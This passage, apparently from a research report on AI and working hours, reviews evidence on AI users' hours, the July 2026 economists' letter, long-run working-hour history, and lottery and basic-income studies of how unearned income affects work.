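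These explanations are plausible, but 3.75 hours a week is a suspiciously large effect for 2023, the only full year in the sample after ChatGPT's release. If the more exposed occupation had 25 more AI users per 100 workers, and only those users worked longer, each would have to work 15 more hours a week to produce that average. The survey also covers different people each year, so it can compare occupations but can't follow one person before and after they start using AI. Other changes to office work after the pandemic could therefore account for part of the difference. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly criticise most work in this field for ranking whole occupations or industries rather than the tasks and skills within them.

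Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with 200 employees. Laura Counts reports their finding that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. The study covers one company in an industry unusually enthusiastic about AI, but it suggests that some people use the time they save to do more work even when they could take it off.

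The software company ActivTrak similarly found that, among its customers, people who used AI worked 90 minutes more a day than those who didn't (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). This doesn't show that AI lengthened their days, since people with too much to do have more reason to try it.

None of these studies found that AI users work less. But the studies all cover employees, who rely on their pay and whose employers largely set their hours. Few of these people could have chosen a fifteen-hour week, however much time AI saved them.

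### The economists' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of economists signed a letter whose claims went well beyond what anyone had measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 people had signed when it came out, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the number soon approached 2,000 and that the signatories included economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

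The signatories agreed that AI "may become radically more powerful" over the next ten years. They wrote that upheaval and job losses "could" follow, along with major gains in living standards, but gave no probabilities. Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) points out that the signatories also named no occupations, sectors or dates for the disruption and proposed no specific laws. The ten-year period applies to the power of AI, so the letter doesn't forecast that jobs will disappear by 2036.

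So many people could sign because both those who expect mass unemployment and those who think it unlikely can agree that it could happen. Cunningham said in the announcement that "we are driving in the fog". Brynjolfsson signed although his own data showed no widespread displacement, so he must be worried mainly about what AI may become.

The four-sentence letter doesn't discuss whether people would be better off with jobs or with an income and free time. The signatories treat employment as something to protect, and want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing workers rather than displacing them. Barnett and colleagues, who welcome full automation, would call that a mistake.

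### Why partial automation doesn't settle the question

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take four hours a week, and AI takes over nine of them. The worker can now do the job in four hours, and so can produce ten times as much in a 40-hour week. If customers want ten times as much, nobody has to leave and pay may well rise. If they want only three times as much, employers need three tenths of the workers. In both cases people can still sell their labour, because the job can't be finished without them.

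Once AI learns the tenth task, employers no longer need anyone, except where customers insist on a person. Until then, statistics could have shown steady employment, rising wages and long hours. So the Yale Budget Lab's results fit both a future with plenty of jobs and one with hardly any.

Imas and his co-authors argue that employment and wages could also change abruptly once coordination among AI agents across a company passes a critical level, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). Improvements in how well AI does individual tasks may change wages and prices gradually.

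Even the effects of today's AI may not have shown up yet. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers whom automation had made unnecessary. If they do the same this time, several years with few layoffs would not rule out many in the next recession.

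New technologies have always created new jobs, which is the strongest historical reason for optimism. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, accepts this, but he said at the same event as Georgieva that AI is the only technology that could also automate the new jobs it creates.

Current data also can't show what people would do with free time under full automation. Almost everyone in these studies needs a wage, and most of the gains from AI haven't reached them as income they could live on. Suppose a marketing assistant in an exposed occupation received the $150,000 a year that Barnett and colleagues imagine. She might leave to look after her father, spend her days arguing online, or keep the job because she likes the people there. We can't tell which from her current hours, because she works late to handle the accounts her manager gave her when the company didn't replace two colleagues.

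## Working hours over 150 years and across countries

Since 1870, workers in Europe and North America have become several times richer, and historians have reconstructed how long they worked over that period. This record is evidence of how people respond to such a rise in income, which three years of data on AI can't provide.

### What a pay rise does to the week

Suppose a joiner works 40 hours a week at £20 an hour, and her pay doubles. She could now earn her old £800 in 20 hours, and because she is richer she may want more free time, which is the income effect. But a four-hour afternoon off now costs her £160 in lost pay instead of £80, which gives her a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. If she settles on 35 hours, she earns £1,400 instead of the £1,600 she would earn at 40 hours, so she has taken three quarters of her raise as money and a quarter as time.

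We can't tell from theory whether the income effect or the substitution effect is stronger. If hours fall as pay rises, the income effect is probably the stronger one, unless something else, such as a law, shortened the week.

### The record since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, compiled working hours for 14 countries from factory surveys and official statistics. In 1870 the average full-time production worker in these countries worked 64 hours a week. By 2000 men worked about 40 hours and women 36. Longer holidays also shortened the working year.

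| Hours worked per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

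The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while the later ones cover everyone with a job. Part of the fall after 1950 therefore comes from the growth of part-time work.

About a third of the total fall in working hours happened between 1913 and 1929, without a sudden jump in pay. After the First World War, unions and workers who had just gained the vote pressed for an eight-hour day, and in 1919 the new International Labour Organization urged every country to adopt it.

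The fall in working hours looks much smaller if we count everybody, not only people with jobs. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, whose figures *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2018) uses for comparison, found that weekly hours per American aged 14 and over fell by only 4.7 over the twentieth century. Each worker did far fewer hours, but many more women took jobs. Time spent at school and on homework rose by less than two hours a week per person, so most of the 4.7 hours went to something other than study.

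### Rich and poor countries today

Bick and colleagues compared countries at a single point in time instead of following them over decades. They collected household surveys from 80 countries and focused on 49 where the surveys ran all year and asked about hours worked in every job during a recent week. They counted unpaid work on a family farm or in a family business, but left out housework and childcare.

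Adults in the poorest third of countries worked 28.5 hours a week on average, compared with 19.0 in the richest third. Across the 49 countries, hours per adult were about 10% lower where output per hour was twice as high. Using data on individual workers, Bick and colleagues found that low personal wages explained most of the long hours in poor countries, and the country's overall wealth explained less.

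Richer countries also have higher taxes, which could discourage work. In a later paper, *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same three economists and Hitoshi Tsujiyama built a model with both taxes and income effects and concluded that income effects matter more.

Newer work casts doubt on how much income matters. *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025) uses surveys from 160 countries, covering 97% of the world's population, and finds only a weak link between a country's wealth and its hours per adult. Teenagers and people over 60 do work less in richer countries. Between the ages of 20 and 59, hours are much the same in rich and poor countries, because men's shorter hours in richer countries are roughly offset by women's additional paid work. An IMF article (2026) on the same research attributes the shorter hours in richer countries more to schools and public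 pensions than to national income itself.

The two teams partly agree, since Bick and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the gap in working hours between rich and poor countries to the share of adults who have a job. They disagree about adults in the middle of life, because Bick and colleagues find shorter hours in richer countries at every age. Gethin and Saez's result doesn't rule out an income effect, because schools and pensions are expensive and a country usually has to become rich before it can pay people to stop working at 65. But if Gethin and Saez are right, a rise in income by itself would do little to shorten a 40-year-old's working week.

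### How rich people would have to be for a fifteen-hour week

Most models of economic growth assume that the income and substitution effects cancel out, so that hours stay constant however rich people get. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, think economists adopted this assumption because hours per person in the United States have hardly changed since 1950. They regard that as an exception, since over longer periods and in most other countries hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year. They then worked out what people's tastes must be like for hours to fall steadily while output grows steadily. A simple formula that fits is

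wellbeing = −2/√c − a × h²/2

where c is weekly spending, h is hours of work and a measures how unpleasant work is. An extra pound adds c^−1.5 to wellbeing. If the joiner's spending doubles, another pound is therefore worth only about 35% as much to her. An hour now earns twice as many pounds, but those pounds are worth only 71% of what an hour's pay was worth before, so she cuts back. She stops when the last hour's pay is worth exactly the trouble of earning it:

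w × c^−1.5 = a × h

Here w is pay per hour. If she spends what she earns, c equals w × h, and the equation simplifies to

h = a^−0.4 × w^−0.2

Boppart and Krusell put the elasticity of hours with respect to wages at −0.2, so hours fall by about 0.2% when wages rise by 1%. They get this from rough long-run averages. Productivity grows by about 2% a year and hours fall by about 0.4% a year, which fits because 1.02 to the power of −0.2 is 0.996. They also cite a study of American households that implies a similar figure, 0.184.

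If this pattern continues, a 40-hour week would fall to 35 hours when wages double and to about 26 when they rise eightfold. A fifteen-hour week would require wages about 135 times as high, which would take almost 250 years at 2% growth a year. Someone working fifteen hours would then earn about 50 times as much as someone working the original 40 hours.

The last two figures are very sensitive to the elasticity. For a fifteen-hour week, wages would have to be only 51 times higher if the elasticity is −0.25, but almost 700 times higher if it is −0.15, and long-run data are consistent with either value. The steady decline is also a simplification, because much of the fall in hours came in the 1910s and 1920s.

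Unearned income leads to a very different answer. Suppose the joiner's pay stays at £20 an hour and she also receives a dividend of £800 a week. The dividend gives her a reason to work less, and an hour off still costs her only £20 in lost pay. The same formula then gives a week of about 21 hours, and a dividend of about £1,240 brings it down to 15. Under full automation, many people would have to live on income of this kind, so the history of wages could make a short week look much further off than it is. The formula may also exaggerate how strongly people respond to a windfall, which evidence from lottery winners can help to test.

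### Keynes's forecast and the years of retirement

Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's forecast with what happened to British men.

| British men | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400 to 800 |
| Paid hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
| Average paid hours per week | 48 | 35 | 15 |
| Years of retirement a 20-year-old could expect | 4.7 | 16.4 | none given |

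Keynes was right about output. American output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, close to the top of the range he predicted. Hours fell by a little over a quarter, but he expected them to fall by two thirds. Boppart and Krusell's formula would have been more accurate. When output per person rises 5.15 times, it predicts that a 48-hour week will fall to about 32 hours, three fewer than British men actually worked.

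Keynes's forecast looks better if we count working hours over a whole life. Crafts calculated that a 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 this share had fallen to 22.8%, and the waking hours he could expect outside paid work had grown by 58%. Crafts estimated that Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have increased those hours by only 53%, based on a guess that Keynes would have assumed retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts forecast in the 1930s.

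This comparison makes the outcome look slightly better than it was, because the time left over includes housework and care. Men do more of both than they did in 1931, when few married women had jobs. Excluding housework and care, lifetime leisure rose by about 42%, compared with the 56.5% that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Crafts counts meals and washing as leisure, which a stricter definition would exclude.

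Nearly 70% of the extra time for leisure and housework comes after retirement. Men's retirements have grown more because men live longer than because they stop work earlier. Of the 11.7 years added to the average retirement, Crafts attributes 8.8 to the fall in death rates since 1931.

Long retirements also help explain why people still work so much before they retire. A man who reached 65 in 1931 could expect to live another 11.4 years, and one who reached 65 in 2011 another 18.3, so the second man needed about 1.6 times as much saved to live equally well. Crafts gives the example of a man with a pension of two thirds of his final salary who goes half-time at 55. He loses five years' worth of full pay over the next ten years, and then a third of his full salary in pension every year until he dies. Going half-time costs him 8.8 years' salary at the life expectancy of 1931 and 11 at that of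 2011.

The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse estimates that a 20-year-old student today will work about 20 hours a week averaged over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for somebody born in 1930. This is not far from Keynes's 15-hour week, but the free time comes mostly as years of study before decades of full-time work and years of retirement after. Old age may not be a bad time to have that leisure, since British people in their late sixties reported higher life satisfaction in 2011–15 than people at any age between 20 and 65.

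### Why Americans work more than Europeans

An hour of work produced about €55 to €60 in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden in 2025, according to *Global Labour Hours in Paid & Unpaid Work* (2025). Since workers in these countries are about equally productive, wages alone can't explain why Americans work several hundred hours a year more than Germans.

The economist Edward Prescott blamed taxes, which rose in Europe after the 1970s and left workers with less of each extra hour's pay. The timing fits, because American hours were falling until Ronald Reagan cut taxes in the 1980s. Boppart and Krusell add that baby boomers reached their main working years at about the same time and more women took jobs.

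Huberman and Minns think the split in working hours is much older. In 1900 American workers had five days off a year, apart from their weekly rest, and Germans had 18. The United States had no federal income tax then, so taxes can't have created the gap, though they may have widened it. By 2000 Americans had 20 days off and Germans 42.5, and this difference accounted for almost half of the gap in yearly hours between the two countries.

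Huberman and Minns find that European hours fell faster than American hours before 1913 partly because more working men could vote. Belgium, for example, gave all men the vote in 1893 and soon passed laws to shorten the week. American states set their own rules, which made national limits hard to achieve, and steady immigration kept up the supply of people willing to work long hours. After the Second World War, American unions largely gave up on a shorter week and bargained for pay instead, while European unions successfully pressed governments for longer paid holidays.

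These causes don't explain the whole gap. Even after accounting for income, Americans, Canadians and Australians worked longer in the late nineteenth century than would be expected by Huberman and Minns, who attribute part of the difference to unknown local factors. In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) uses New Zealand's history to argue that Huberman and Minns underrate what governments outside Europe could do to shorten hours.

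### Why the best paid came to work the longest

A century ago, well-educated men worked shorter hours than labourers. In 1974, British men with more education still did less paid work, averaging 5 hours 20 minutes a day across all seven days of the week, against 5 hours 56 minutes for men with little education. By 2014 the more educated men worked longer, averaging 5 hours 32 minutes against 5 hours 18 minutes. Bick and colleagues similarly find that better-paid people work shorter hours than lower-paid people within most countries, but the same or longer hours in the richest countries.

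This is a problem for the view that wealth brings leisure, and Boppart and Krusell admit that their theory predicts the opposite. They suggest that some people earn high pay for only a few years and work hard while it lasts. Employers may also pay more per hour to people who work longer. If a law firm paid £120 an hour for a 60-hour week and £60 an hour for a 30-hour week, a lawyer who halved her hours would lose three quarters of her income. The last 30 hours would earn her £180 each on average, so she might work 60 hours even if she would rather work 45.

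The incentive to work long hours grows with the pay gap between the top job and the one below it. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman use this to explain why people work longer hours in the United States than in Germany. If a promotion doubles somebody's pay, it makes sense to stay late to win it, and the American pay scale has more of these jumps.

Long hours among today's high earners therefore don't show that everyone would work long hours if everyone were rich, because a rise in one person's pay relative to colleagues differs from a rise in everybody's pay. The highly educated do get some of their leisure later, because they live longer. Crafts estimates that a British man with a degree can expect 5.5 more years of retirement than one without qualifications.

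### Why hours haven't fallen further

Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs offers one explanation. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that as people get richer, they compete more for things that can't become plentiful, such as a house near the best school. Two families who want the same house may each work ten hours of overtime to outbid the other. The price rises, only one family gets the house, and neither can cut back alone without being outbid. Limits on everyone's hours could make both better off, so Hirsch's argument fits what happened in Europe, where people took more time off once laws extended it to everyone.

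Huberman and Minns find that hours were longer where pay was more unequal before 1900, and other economists have found the same for the late twentieth century. But unequal pay also makes each extra hour more rewarding, as in the law firm, so the link doesn't prove that people were trying to keep up with their neighbours. Hirsch's theory also doesn't easily explain Germany, where yearly hours fell by about a fifth between 1973 and 2000 while the country grew richer. Competition for position may slow the decline in hours, but it doesn't always stop it.

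Gary Becker and Staffan Linder offered a different explanation: free time gets more expensive as people get richer. Becker pointed out in 1965 that everything people enjoy takes time as well as money. A three-hour dinner with a £30 bill costs £90 to somebody who could have spent the time earning £20 an hour. If pay doubles, the dinner costs £150, while a new television, which takes no time to buy, costs what it did before. Linder concluded in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that rich people would own ever more things and feel short of time to use them.

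Becker's argument is a more detailed version of the substitution effect, and it may well describe how busy people feel. But it implies that hours should rise with wages, and over the long run they fell. Entertainment also became cheaper and more varied, which made free time more attractive. The economic historian Dora Costa thinks this is one reason Americans came to enjoy retirement. Becker's argument also can't explain why French workers take many more hours off than Americans, since an hour off costs both about the same.

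Institutions explain the differences between countries better, but it is hard to tell whether laws shorten the working week or follow from people already wanting shorter hours. Britain and the United States never ratified the eight-hour convention of 1919, yet their working weeks shortened by nine and ten hours respectively between 1913 and 1929, about as much as elsewhere. Boppart and Krusell argue that over a century institutions must follow people's preferences, since richer voters ask for more time off. Their argument does not explain why voters in equally rich countries asked for such different hours.

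A more recent explanation is that most people never received the gains from higher productivity. In *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (2026), Stella, a software developer in Sweden, calculates that an hour of work in American business produces two and a half times as much as in 1973, so 16 hours would now produce what 40 did then. But an hour's pay for private employees who aren't managers or supervisors buys only 19% more, leaving housing out of the prices. Those workers need 34 hours to buy what they could buy with 40 in 1973. Stella attributes about a fifth of the 18-hour gap between 16 and 34 to gains that went to the owners of capital, and about two fifths to the pay of higher-paid workers growing faster than everyone else's. The remainder is a mix of benefits, prices and measures that don't match.

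The pay gap probably helps explain why American hours stopped falling, and Boppart and Krusell also list stagnant middle incomes among the reasons. But it can't explain most of the missing leisure. With an elasticity of −0.2, a 19% pay rise would cut a 40-hour week to about 38.6 hours. If ordinary pay had risen to two and a half times its starting level, the week would have fallen to about 33 hours. So the missing pay accounts for roughly five hours a week, and workers would have used the rest of the gain to buy more.

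Two other facts count against Stella's explanation. Between 1950 and 1973 ordinary pay kept up fairly well with productivity and rose by 66%, which should have cut hours by about 10%, but in Huberman and Minns's figures yearly hours per American worker fell by only 3%. And since 1973 the Americans whose pay has risen most have worked the longest hours.

### Cowen's delayed leisure

Tyler Cowen, who signed the economists' letter of July 2026, expects AI to make people work harder before it eventually increases total leisure, and he doesn't expect mass unemployment. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind that month, Cowen (2026), then 64, called the extra free time a "leisure dividend" and predicted that he would never see it unless AI greatly extended his life.

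The delay comes from a substitution effect that includes future pay. Suppose an hour spent learning to use AI raises a 20-year-old's pay by one penny an hour for the rest of a 40-year career. At 1,800 hours a year, that hour is worth £720, far more than any employer would pay for an hour of their work today. Spending the hour with friends instead means giving up that £720, even though their current wage hasn't changed. Cowen says that he works much harder because of AI, although nobody makes him, and that an 18-year-old has even more reason to.

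Cowen compares this with retirement. Economists usually expect people to spread their leisure evenly over their lives, but in practice people have worked intensively when young and kept their free time for the end. He thinks AI will make this pattern more extreme, with years of exhausting work followed by a long rest.

The argument depends on how long the skill lasts. If a new model makes it useless after three years, the same hour is worth £54 instead of £720. Cowen complains that new models now arrive faster than he can get used to them. Part of the reward also comes from being ahead of others, as he acknowledges when he talks about the danger of falling behind. If every 18-year-old puts in the extra hours, few of them gain an advantage, and the effort becomes another of Hirsch's bidding wars.

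Jiang and colleagues found that people in occupations exposed to AI work longer, which is consistent with Cowen's forecast but, for the reasons already given, only weak evidence for it. The drop in hiring of young workers is less encouraging, because people who can't get a first job can't work intensively and be paid for it. Cowen was also speaking to people at a leading AI company, who are unusually well rewarded for working hard.

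Cowen leaves open who would pay for this future leisure. Today's pensioners live on savings from decades of wages or on taxes that younger workers pay. If people must save for the leisure themselves, they have a reason to work even longer hours now, as Crafts found with retirement. They wouldn't need to if the owners of the machines paid for it through taxes or a national fund.

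## Lotteries, basic income trials and shorter weeks: what people do when work becomes optional

If the owners of machines paid for everyone's leisure through taxes or a national fund, people would get money without working for it. A few people already do, because they won a lottery or because researchers picked them at random for monthly payments. Recipients are chosen by chance, so if they then work less than similar people who weren't chosen, the extra income is the likely cause.

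### Lottery winners

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) studied about 200,000 Swedes aged 21 to 64 who had played one of three lotteries. People who buy more tickets win more, and may also differ in how much they want to work. So the study compared only players whose prizes differed by luck alone, such as 1,509 savers who each won exactly one prize in the same December 1990 draw.

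A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000 after tax, cut the winner's working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%. Winners started working less almost immediately, and their earnings were still lower ten years later. People who stopped working accounted for roughly 40% of the lost earnings in the first five years, and most of the rest came from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. They didn't retire noticeably earlier either, probably because the Swedish pension system steers most people towards retiring at 65.

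Some of the prizes were large enough to make work optional. The biggest lump sum, 5 million kronor, would provide about 223,000 kronor a year for 30 years at 2% interest, compared with a median Swedish disposable income of 170,000 kronor in 2000. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the effect per krona varies with prize size. At a 4% reduction in hours per million kronor, someone who won five million would still work about 80% of their old hours. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, also concludes that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins.

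American lottery winners seem to react more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, found that each extra dollar of unearned income cut a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings and spent the remaining 60 cents. Higher-income households gave up more of their earnings than poorer ones.

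### Monthly payments

Lottery players are not representative of the people who would receive a public dividend, and most winners don't get their money monthly. Two recent trials more closely resemble such a dividend.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years from two non-profit organisations, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low incomes. Their households had earned $29,900 on average in 2019, and the $1,000 payments raised that by about 40%.

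Recipients worked 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30.3 hours including people without a job. Recipients and their partners together worked 2.4 hours less. The estimated fall in employment was 2.2 percentage points based on participants' own answers, 6.6 points based on employers' reports to the state, and 3.9 points when Vivalt and colleagues combined the two. The first version of the trial's NBER Working Paper reported a fall of 2.0 points.

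A fall of 3.9 points is enough to explain the whole drop in hours. If each of those people would otherwise have worked 40 hours, the average falls by 0.039 × 40, or about 1.6 hours. So the money mostly led some people to leave a job or take longer to find the next one, while few of those who stayed took a shorter week. Those who stayed may not have been able to choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of people with a job said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

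The German trial found almost the reverse. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years with 1,580 who didn't. Around 140,000 private donors paid for the trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. When it began, all the participants were 21 to 40 and lived alone, and 94% had paid work. The payments raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%.

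The share of recipients with a job did not fall. The share in full-time work fell by about 5 points and the share in part-time work rose by 3, but with so few recipients, either change could be due to chance. In surveys, recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, with a margin of error from 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more. Researchers had wondered whether people with a secure income would move to more pleasant but lower-paid jobs. German recipients applied for fewer jobs than the control group, and American recipients who worked had jobs no better than anybody else's.

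### Hours lost per $10,000

The results are easier to compare as weekly working hours lost for every $10,000 of yearly unearned income. The American trial paid $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, so its loss of 1.37 hours a week comes to 1.2 hours per $10,000. The German trial paid €14,400 a year, about $15,800 at $1.10 to the euro, so its loss of 1.35 hours comes to 0.9 hours per $10,000.

A lottery prize is harder to convert, because winners can spread it over as many years as they like. Cesarini and colleagues use a 2% interest rate and assume that the average winner will live another 30 years. On those figures a prize of P provides a yearly income of

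P × 0.02 / (1 − 1.02^−30)

which comes to $6,250 for a prize of $140,000. These are dollars of 2010, worth about $8,400 at 2022 prices, so the loss is 1.3 divided by 0.84, or 1.5 hours.

Golosov and colleagues measured earnings, so converting their result into hours requires an assumption about pay. They found that a household with $10,000 of unearned income gives up $5,000 in earnings. If that loss comes only from working less, it amounts to 167 hours a year, or 3.2 a week, at $30 an hour, roughly the American average in 2022. At $20 an hour, it would be 4.8 hours a week.

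| Who received the money | Extra income per year | Weekly hours lost | Weekly hours lost per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery winners | $8,400 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| American trial, recipients alone | $11,400 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| American trial, recipients with their partners | $11,400 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| German trial | $15,800 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| American lottery winners' households | $10,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

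The German figure rises to 1.4 if we count only the money recipients spent, because they saved more than a third of what they received. The Swedish figure depends on spreading the prize over 30 years. If winners planned to use it up in the 16 years before they turned 65, each year's income would be larger and the loss per $10,000 would fall to about one hour.

The American lottery result is an outlier even if we compare earnings directly. On the same assumptions, a Swedish prize of 100 kronor provides about 4.5 kronor a year and cuts the winner's earnings by 1.07 kronor a year, or 24 öre per krona of income. Spouses also earn less, which raises the household's loss by 23%, to about 29 öre. In the American trial, households lost 29 cents of other income per dollar. Middle-aged Swedish lottery players and young, poor Americans thus gave up about the same fraction, while American lottery winners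 gave up 50 cents per dollar. Vivalt and colleagues warn that such fractions depend heavily on how much of a prize researchers count as income for the current year, which may explain part of the gap.

We used a formula from Boppart and Krusell's work on long-run hours to predict that a dividend of £1,240 a week would bring a joiner's 40-hour week down to 15. If E is her weekly earnings and d is the dividend, E × (E + d)^1.5 stays constant while her hourly pay doesn't change. A dividend equal to 1% of her earnings then cuts those earnings by 0.6%, so she gives up 60p of earnings for the first pound she receives. Only the American lottery winners cut their earnings at close to that rate.

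To get down to 15 hours, the joiner has to give up £500 of her £800 a week. If she gave up 50p of earnings for each pound of dividend, she would need a dividend of £1,000 a week. If she gave up only 16p, in line with the 16 cents per dollar that individual recipients gave up in the American trial, she would need about £3,100. The formula describes whole countries growing richer over a century, while laws, holidays and pensions changed along with incomes. An individual with a windfall still has the same employer and the same working week.

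At the same rates of 0.9 to 1.5 hours per $10,000, the $150,000 a year that Barnett and colleagues imagine might lead people to work 13 to 23 fewer hours a week, so somebody on a 40-hour week would still work 17 to 27 hours. This calculation extrapolates the trials' results to payments roughly ten times as large and assumes that jobs still exist at today's wages, but it suggests that even a very generous dividend might not end paid work.

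### Where the time went

The lottery studies rely on official records, which don't show how winners spent their days. Both trials asked.

American participants used a phone app to record their activities in 15-minute blocks on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Recipients worked less and spent most of the freed time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. Neither social nor solitary leisure clearly rose on its own. Vivalt and colleagues also found no detectable change in time spent with friends, children or anybody else. The closest to a clear change was that recipients spent less time with their boss.

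A change in who recipients spent time with would have been hard to detect, since they gained only about 12 minutes a day. But the diaries were precise enough to rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. Parents didn't spend more time looking after their children. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, its own summary of the trial, reports that single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, twice the average. This might suggest that they wanted the time for their families, but the evidence is weak, and the later version of the paper found larger falls in income among people without children at home.

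In Germany, time with friends did rise. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, asked participants how many hours a week they spent on each of nine kinds of activity.

| Hours per week | Recipients | Control group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 9.8 | 8.5 | +1.3 |
| Partner | 13.5 | 11.8 | +1.7 |
| Family | 6.8 | 6.1 | +0.8 |
| Volunteering | 1.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
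| Sleep | 49.1 | 47.9 | +1.2 |
| Entertainment | 17.8 | 18.1 | −0.3 |

Only the rise in time with friends was statistically significant. Testing nine activities gives a fair chance of finding at least one apparent effect by luck, and after the usual correction for this, the rise is no longer significant.

The hours also don't add up, since recipients gained about 5.5 hours a week across all nine activities, four times as much as they cut from paid work. Some of the gap is probably double counting, since an evening watching a film with a partner could count as both entertainment and time with the partner, and some is noise in a group of 107. Still, every kind of time with other people went up, while entertainment didn't.

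If the German result is real, money may have mattered more than free time. Recipients spent €188 a month more on travel than the control group and €37 more on leisure activities, and gave about €89 more to relatives, friends and charities. Someone who can afford the train fare can visit a friend in another city without working less. The German participants also lived alone, so they had more to gain from company than the Americans, whose households had three members on average. The money let recipients do some unpaid relational labour while keeping their jobs.

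Neither trial has a category for the exchange of opinion. An hour spent arguing on a social platform would probably count as entertainment or solitary leisure, and an evening of political talk as time with friends. The American app had a category for community engagement, which showed no clear change.

### More time without more money

Lotteries and trials give people money, which they can use to work less. Governments and employers can also shorten the working week directly, and recessions shorten it against people's will. In these cases nobody receives unearned income, so the results don't fit on the scale above, but people gain more time or far more people gain it.

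Japan lowered its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 in steps between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea began to lower its own from 44 to 40 in 2004. Employers could still ask for longer hours, but they had to pay overtime rates sooner. Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh, in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (2012), compared time diaries from before and after the changes. Paid work per person fell in both countries, and people spent the extra time on leisure and personal care, with no increase in housework.

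Japan's shorter working week is the closest evidence of what happens when a whole society gets free time together. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a lottery, because Japan's economy also slowed sharply in the early 1990s and companies would have needed fewer hours anyway.

So far, only companies that wanted to try a four-day week have adopted one. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025) on 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, who kept their full pay for six months while their employers shortened the week. On average, they worked about five fewer hours a week, rather than the eight hours of a full day off. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, compared with 285 employees at 12 companies that had kept their usual hours. Part of the improvement was associated with better sleep and less fatigue. The study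 mainly measured health and burnout, so it provides little evidence about how people used the free day. Companies that volunteer for a trial also expect it to succeed, and these companies reorganised their work beforehand to make sure it did.

*Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), by Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis, compares time diaries from US states where paid work fell by different amounts in the 2008–09 recession. For every ten hours of lost work, people spent about five on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about three on work at home such as cooking, cleaning and repairs. They spent most of the rest on childcare, education and health, and less than one hour looking for a job.

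The contrast over housework can be explained by income. People who lose income as well as hours cook instead of eating out and fix their own cars, so they buy fewer services. Japanese and Korean workers did not need to do this. If AI freed time without replacing the lost wages, people would spend some of that time on chores they used to pay others to do, and Imas's relational sector would lose customers.

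### When everybody stops at once

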